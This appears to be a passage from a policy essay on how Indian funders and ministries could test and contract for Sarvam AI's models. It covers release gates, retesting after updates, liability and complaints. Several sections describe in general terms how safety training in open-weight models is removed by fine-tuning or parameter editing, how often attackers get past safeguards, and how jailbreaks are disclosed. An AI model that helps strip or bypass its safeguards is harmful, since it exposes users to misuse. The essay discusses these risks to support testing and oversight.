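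If a funder held back the last 10 per cent of its support until the release gate, the amount withheld on Sarvam's earlier bill would be Rs 24.7 crore. That is nearly 15 times the Rs 1.67 crore budgeted for the test in the worked budget, so the developer would not save money by skipping it. But it is only about 1 per cent of what Sarvam raised in June, and an early launch might be worth more to the company.

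The agreement therefore needs remedies other than money, such as exclusion from the next round of subsidised computing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* links the government's small stake in Sarvam to that computing, and the stake might provide another remedy. An agreement could give the government more shares if a developer released a model without permission, though other investors would probably resist.

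Penalties can also do harm. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, warn that a policy that punishes failure will discourage the risk-taking that new technology needs. A funder can avoid most of this harm by penalising developers for skipping or hiding a test, but not for failing one. A developer whose model fails should get time, and if possible some money, to repair it.

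### How a release gate works

A release gate needs a procedure that leaves no doubt about which version passed. It could run like this:

1. The developer stops changing the model and calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It gives the tester a copy, along with the results of its own tests.
3. The tester runs the prompts that the developer has not seen, within an agreed time, such as 30 days.
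4. The outside panel accepts the results, rejects them or sets conditions, in a written decision that lists the hashes.
5. The developer publishes the files, and anyone who downloads them can check that the hashes match.

Compressed copies need their own hashes and at least a short test. Sarvam published its November weights in two formats. Kanchwala reports that the compressed one is 65 GB and runs on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory. Small organisations will probably choose that one, so testing only the full-sized version would be a mistake.

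The agreement also has to cover what happens if the tester misses the deadline. If the model passed automatically after 30 days, a ministry that wanted a quick launch could understaff the tester. But if the wait were open-ended, the developer would suffer for a delay it didn't cause. One compromise is to let the developer offer the model on its own servers after the deadline, provided that it has run its own tests and the service is not public. The developer can still withdraw the model if the tester's results turn out to be bad.

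The clause should cover every copy that leaves the project, including previews, copies for business partners and fine-tuned versions. The only exception should be copies given to named researchers who have agreed in writing not to pass on the weights.

### Why open weights make the gate decisive

If Sarvam's original 105B model turned out to be dangerous, the government could remove it from AIKosh and ask Sarvam to delete its page on Hugging Face. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies, and they could lawfully keep using and sharing them because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable. An unrelated Hugging Face account already hosts what appears to be a copy of the model.

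Other people can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers harmful requests, or by editing the parameters that produce refusals. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* says this takes little expertise or money, and counts thousands of such versions of advanced models on Hugging Face.

A company that runs its own model can make up for weak refusals with other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, because each sometimes fails. In the tests it summarises, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. When a model is released openly, only the safeguards built in during training go with the weights, and further training can undo them. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*,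 the 2026 edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

Testing refusals is useful even if anybody can remove them, because most organisations that download a national model have no reason to do so. A start-up building a farming helpline will probably use the model as it comes. Its callers then depend on the model's safety training, and refusal tests protect them. The tests do little against a criminal willing to alter the model, so for severe harms the panel needs to know what the model can do with its refusals removed.

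The two kinds of test should lead to different decisions. If the model refuses too few harmful requests, the developer can fix this and publish the model later. If the model would give an attacker substantially more help than the models anyone can already download, better refusals will not solve the problem, so the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model only on its own servers.

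### What is still possible after an open release

The developer can still publish a corrected version, describe the fault on every official download page and warn the organisations it knows are using the old version. Ministries can make this easier by keeping a register of the exact version each service uses. Without one, a funder that learns of a dangerous fault would have to telephone departments one by one.

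The government also controls some of the places where its departments find models. *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* describes a government language platform with more than 350 models, including Sarvam's open ones. The division that runs the platform could label a faulty version of a model or stop offering it. This would protect departments that use the platform, but not a hospital that had downloaded its own copy.

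Outside testing can also continue after release, and open weights make it easier. A dataset on Hugging Face contains three Sarvam models' answers to prompts about risks in India, with scores for safety, privacy, fairness and other qualities. A funder would have to check who made the dataset and how they scored the answers before relying on it. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test without Sarvam's permission.

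These duties should last as long as people are likely to use the model, which may be much longer than the developer supports it. Sarvam AI no longer offers Sarvam-M, the model used in most of the published attack tests, through its own service, but other companies have also offered it, including NVIDIA (*sarvam-m*, 2025). A funder could require warnings and corrections for three years after release, and for longer if a public service still uses the model.

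### Contracts for public services

A ministry has to test the complete application, because the service can be unsafe even if the model is safe. The model may be accurate on pension rules, but the speech recognition may transcribe the caller's number incorrectly, or the service may have the model answer from an outdated document. Testing the model alone would not reveal either fault.

The ministry also needs its own signed contract. Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) offer its products "as-is", with no warranty that the results are accurate. They limit Sarvam's total liability to the fees paid for the product over the previous 12 months or Rs 1,000, whichever is greater, with exceptions for gross negligence, death and personal injury.

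That limit could be tiny. Sarvam charges Rs 10 per million tokens of input to its 105B model and Rs 25 per million tokens of output. Suppose a text helpline has a million conversations a year, and each uses 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output:

(2,000 × Rs 10) + (500 × Rs 25) = Rs 32,500 a year

The ministry could normally recover no more than this for a whole year of mistakes. It might even owe Sarvam money, because customers agree to cover the company's costs from claims arising from their dealings with people they contact through the service.

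The terms could also prevent safety testing. They forbid customers to probe systems for weaknesses outside an official bug bounty programme, or to use the products for scams and phishing. A red-teamer who asks the model to write a phishing message may technically break the second rule, so the contract should give testers written permission.

A signed agreement takes priority over Sarvam's terms, so the ministry can use one to replace the liability limit, add its own tests and decide who pays when a wrong answer makes someone lose a pension. It should do this before it builds the service, while it can still choose another supplier.

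### When an update needs new tests

In November, Sarvam replaced the weights behind sarvam-105b and sarvam-105b-conversations without changing either name. It recommends the conversations version for voice agents and customer service, the kind of work a ministry would most likely want it for. In the company's own testing, the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1 (葉, 2026, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*).

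These improvements are large enough to justify retesting, because a model that has changed this much may also respond differently to harmful requests. Sarvam's technical page contains no safety results, and the only known limitation it lists is that reasoning can use up the space for an answer. The headline scores may also be out of date. The results in mathematics, web research and Indian languages match those in an earlier copy of Sarvam AI's page, so they probably describe the old weights.

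Sarvam already handles some other models in a way that would suit a ministry better. Its record of product changes shows that its new voice model, Bulbul V4, has a different name from V3, and that customers using V3 for voice agents had until 30 November to switch. The DeepSeek model that Sarvam hosts has "1017" in its name, apparently to identify the version. Sarvam could also give each version of its own language model a distinct name and let customers decide when to move.

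Automatic updates do let Sarvam repair a dangerous fault for every customer at once, including those who would never switch versions themselves. A contract can keep this advantage by allowing emergency repairs without notice, as long as the ministry tests the new version within two weeks and can go back to the old one. For all other updates, the supplier should give notice and keep the tested version running for, say, 90 days.

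The contract should list the changes that require new tests, so that the supplier does not decide for itself which updates are minor.

| Change | Test before the change goes live |
|---|---|
| New weights, under any name | All the old prompts, a set of new ones, and the complete service |
| Fine-tuning by the ministry or a contractor | The same as for new weights |
| A compressed copy | The short test in every language |
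| New instructions, source documents or filter | Every task that the change could affect, in every language |
| Permission to update records or send money | The agent tests as well as the chat tests |
| Settings, such as how long the model reasons | A sample of the old prompts |
| Price or billing | None |

Settings are on the list because they can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Switching off reasoning on sarvam-105b also lowers the default temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which reduces random variation in the model's wording.

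Rerunning the old prompts can also show whether an update has made the model less safe. The tester looks only at the prompts on which the old and new versions differ, where one gave a safe answer and the other a harmful one. If the update made no difference overall, about half of these changes should be for the worse. Suppose ten answers in Tamil changed. The chance that nine or more would be for the worse is:

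(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

Such a result would justify holding the update until native speakers had read the answers. With ten changes in each of 22 languages, a harmless update would cause at least one false alarm about 21 per cent of the time. That rate is acceptable when a false alarm takes only a few hours of reading to check.

Customers may come to update Sarvam's models as often as the company does. Sarvam plans to open its fine-tuning platform to all customers in late 2026, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models*. A department that fine-tunes a model on its own letters creates a version that neither Sarvam nor the funder has tested, so the department becomes the developer for testing purposes.

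### Models that a funded company hosts but did not train

On 16 November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs other developers' open-weight models on computers in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) counted eight models at the launch, six of them Chinese. By early December, Sarvam AI's *Open-Weight Models* listed twelve, including two from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai and one each from Moonshot and Alibaba. Sarvam had already offered an earlier Z.ai model and a Google model in a trial (Sarvam AI, *Open-Source Models*).

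Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the public reaction to Sarvam, which had become a symbol of India's independence in AI. Most of the argument was about money. Bordoloi objected that public funds were subsidising processors that mainly ran Chinese models, although Sarvam says it obtained the processors without government support. Krishnan saw no misuse of government support, partly "based on what Sarvam has told us".

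Krishnan may well be right, but a funder should be able to check. The funding agreement could give an auditor access to records of which processors ran which models. The auditor could then determine whether the subsidy paid for the hosting, but not whether the hosted models are safe for their users.

There is a case for making Sarvam test the other developers' models it offers. Customers may trust a model more because a government-backed company offers it. Sarvam also advertises that switching models takes a change to one line of code, so a contractor that built a ministry's helpline on Sarvam's own model could easily move it to a Chinese one. Callers would not know about the switch, even if the new model gave worse answers in Odia or followed the Chinese government's position on the disputed border. Sarvam's own model is currently the cheapest chat model on its price list, but the introductory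 price ends with the year.

The case against a testing duty is stronger when Sarvam hosts models for ordinary customers. Anyone can already download these models, so Sarvam's hosting adds little to what a criminal could do with them. Other Indian companies could host the same models with no duty to test them, and the catalogue changes so often that full tests in 22 languages might be out of date within weeks. Krishnan also pointed out that AI companies need revenue, and that the government uses similar services because they keep data in the country.

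A reasonable rule would tie testing duties to public funding and public services. If a hosted model runs on subsidised processors, the funder should require the same tests as for any other general release. If a public service uses the model, the ministry should test the complete application, regardless of who trained or hosts the model. If the hosting company fine-tunes the model, it should test the result as it would its own model. For everything else it hosts, the company should only have to name the developer, the exact version and any safety tests it has run itself. NVIDIA does part of this for Sarvam-M by telling users that it neither owns nor developed the model and linking to the developer's page.

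Hosting also creates a risk that customers' data will be stolen. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets sell prompts and answers taken from hosting companies for about $1,000 per terabyte, and that the material can include passwords and details of banks' internal networks. They argue that India has no mature security standard for such companies. Storing customers' data in India protects it from foreign court orders but not from theft. Every funded company that hosts models should therefore have to pass an outside security audit, whichever models it runs.

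Someone also has to be responsible for the model's answers. Ola Krutrim, another Indian hosting company, disclaims responsibility for third-party output in its terms, and the Chinese developer has no contract with the ministry. Unless the ministry's contract makes the host or the contractor liable, the ministry alone is probably responsible.

### Precedents in procurement and research

Governments already impose similar conditions on other purchases, as India does for cloud services and for computer equipment in the electricity sector. A ministry without a specialist lawyer could start from the European Union's voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It would have to add clauses on the languages to test in, the pass marks and the right to retest.

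Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it and to publish the assessment. Departments must also test for unintended bias and tell people how to challenge a decision. Outside experts must review systems with a greater impact. Canada imposed these duties through an internal government rule, without waiting for a general AI law. But the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about people, so a chatbot that only explains the pension rules might fall outside it.

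The closest precedent for a release gate comes from research grants. Under American federal rules, a university that receives a grant for research on people cannot begin work with them until an ethics board has approved the study. Universities have followed this rule for decades, so it would be hard to call a similar condition on model funding impossible to meet. However, the board often belongs to the university that will receive the money, a weakness that a release gate should avoid.

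### Contract conditions compared with legislation

Contracts are much faster than legislation. IndiaAI could have had a testing clause in force within months of its call for proposals, while Brazil's Congress is still working on its AI bill.

A grant agreement binds Sarvam, but not a start-up that downloads Sarvam's model and modifies it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The model's Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid this. A different licence could, but an individual who ignored the ban would be hard to find. A law would reach further than a grant agreement because it could at least cover every company that offers such a modified model to the public.

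A funding agreement, unlike a law, may stay private, so an official could announce strict conditions and quietly waive them. The agreement should therefore require both sides to publish the testing clauses and any later exceptions.

Contracts and laws differ most after the grant ends. A contract can require some duties to continue, such as reporting incidents and giving testers access, but by then the funder has no more money to withhold. It could still sue or refuse future support, though a company with rich investors may not need that support. A law continues to apply whether or not the company wants anything from the government.

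Contract conditions are a better starting point than legislation because they can be introduced quickly and cover the models the public is paying for. Legislators would also learn from the first few rounds of testing which tests find real faults. A right to complain needs a law sooner, because people who call a helpline are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

### What to publish and what to withhold

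For each version that passes the gate, the funder should publish the panel's decision and reasons, the hashes and the name of the tester. It should also publish the number of prompts and failures for each language and harm, with over-refusals counted separately. A plain-language list of known faults would help a ministry more than an average score. The report should include any earlier tests the model failed, because the number of attempts a developer needed is part of its record.

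The tester should withhold dangerous material, anything that identifies a real person, and the prompts reserved for future tests. Once the tester retires those prompts, it can publish them for other researchers to use.

Deciding when to publish a jailbreak is harder, because it depends on how the developer released the model. Security researchers often wait until a company has repaired a fault before describing it, which works when the company runs the model on its own servers. With open weights, the old version remains in use after the repair, so publishing the jailbreak would help people attack every service that had not updated. The tester should publish the type of attack and its success rate, but give the exact wording only to the developer and known deployers.

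### How people can complain

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a government helpline should not need to know which company made the model. The ministry runs the service, so it should take the complaint, correct the mistake and settle the costs with its suppliers afterwards. Sarvam's standard terms would not help the caller much. Users can complain by email, and disputes that last more than 60 days go to arbitration in Bengaluru, in English, with no group claims.

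The service should tell callers at the start that they are talking to a machine, and let them reach a person by asking in their own language. It should store each conversation with a reference number and the exact version of the model used, so that staff can find out what went wrong. Sarvam's voice platform can send recordings and reports to a customer's own servers every day, so the ministry need not depend on the supplier for evidence. The ministry must protect those recordings and delete them after a fixed period.

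Deadlines for deciding complaints should depend on the harm. A person who has lost a payment needs a decision within days, and the payment should continue while staff look into the complaint. A complaint about an insulting answer can take longer. If the ministry rejects a complaint, the caller should be able to take it to a body outside the ministry, such as an ombudsman.

Indians can already complain about government departments through CPGRAMS, a national online portal. Under the Right to Information Act, they can also ask a public body for documents such as a test report. The body normally has 30 days to reply, though it can withhold trade secrets and some security information. Neither system was designed for a farmer who received bad advice by voice and does not read English or Hindi, so the helpline itself has to accept spoken complaints in every language it offers.

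The ministry should count complaints by language and subject, pass serious ones to the developer as incidents and turn the rest into prompts for the next test. But a low count in Santali may only mean that Santali speakers have given up on the service, and many users will never find out that an answer was wrong. The ministry should therefore call back a small random sample of users in each language, with their consent, and check whether the advice they received was correct.
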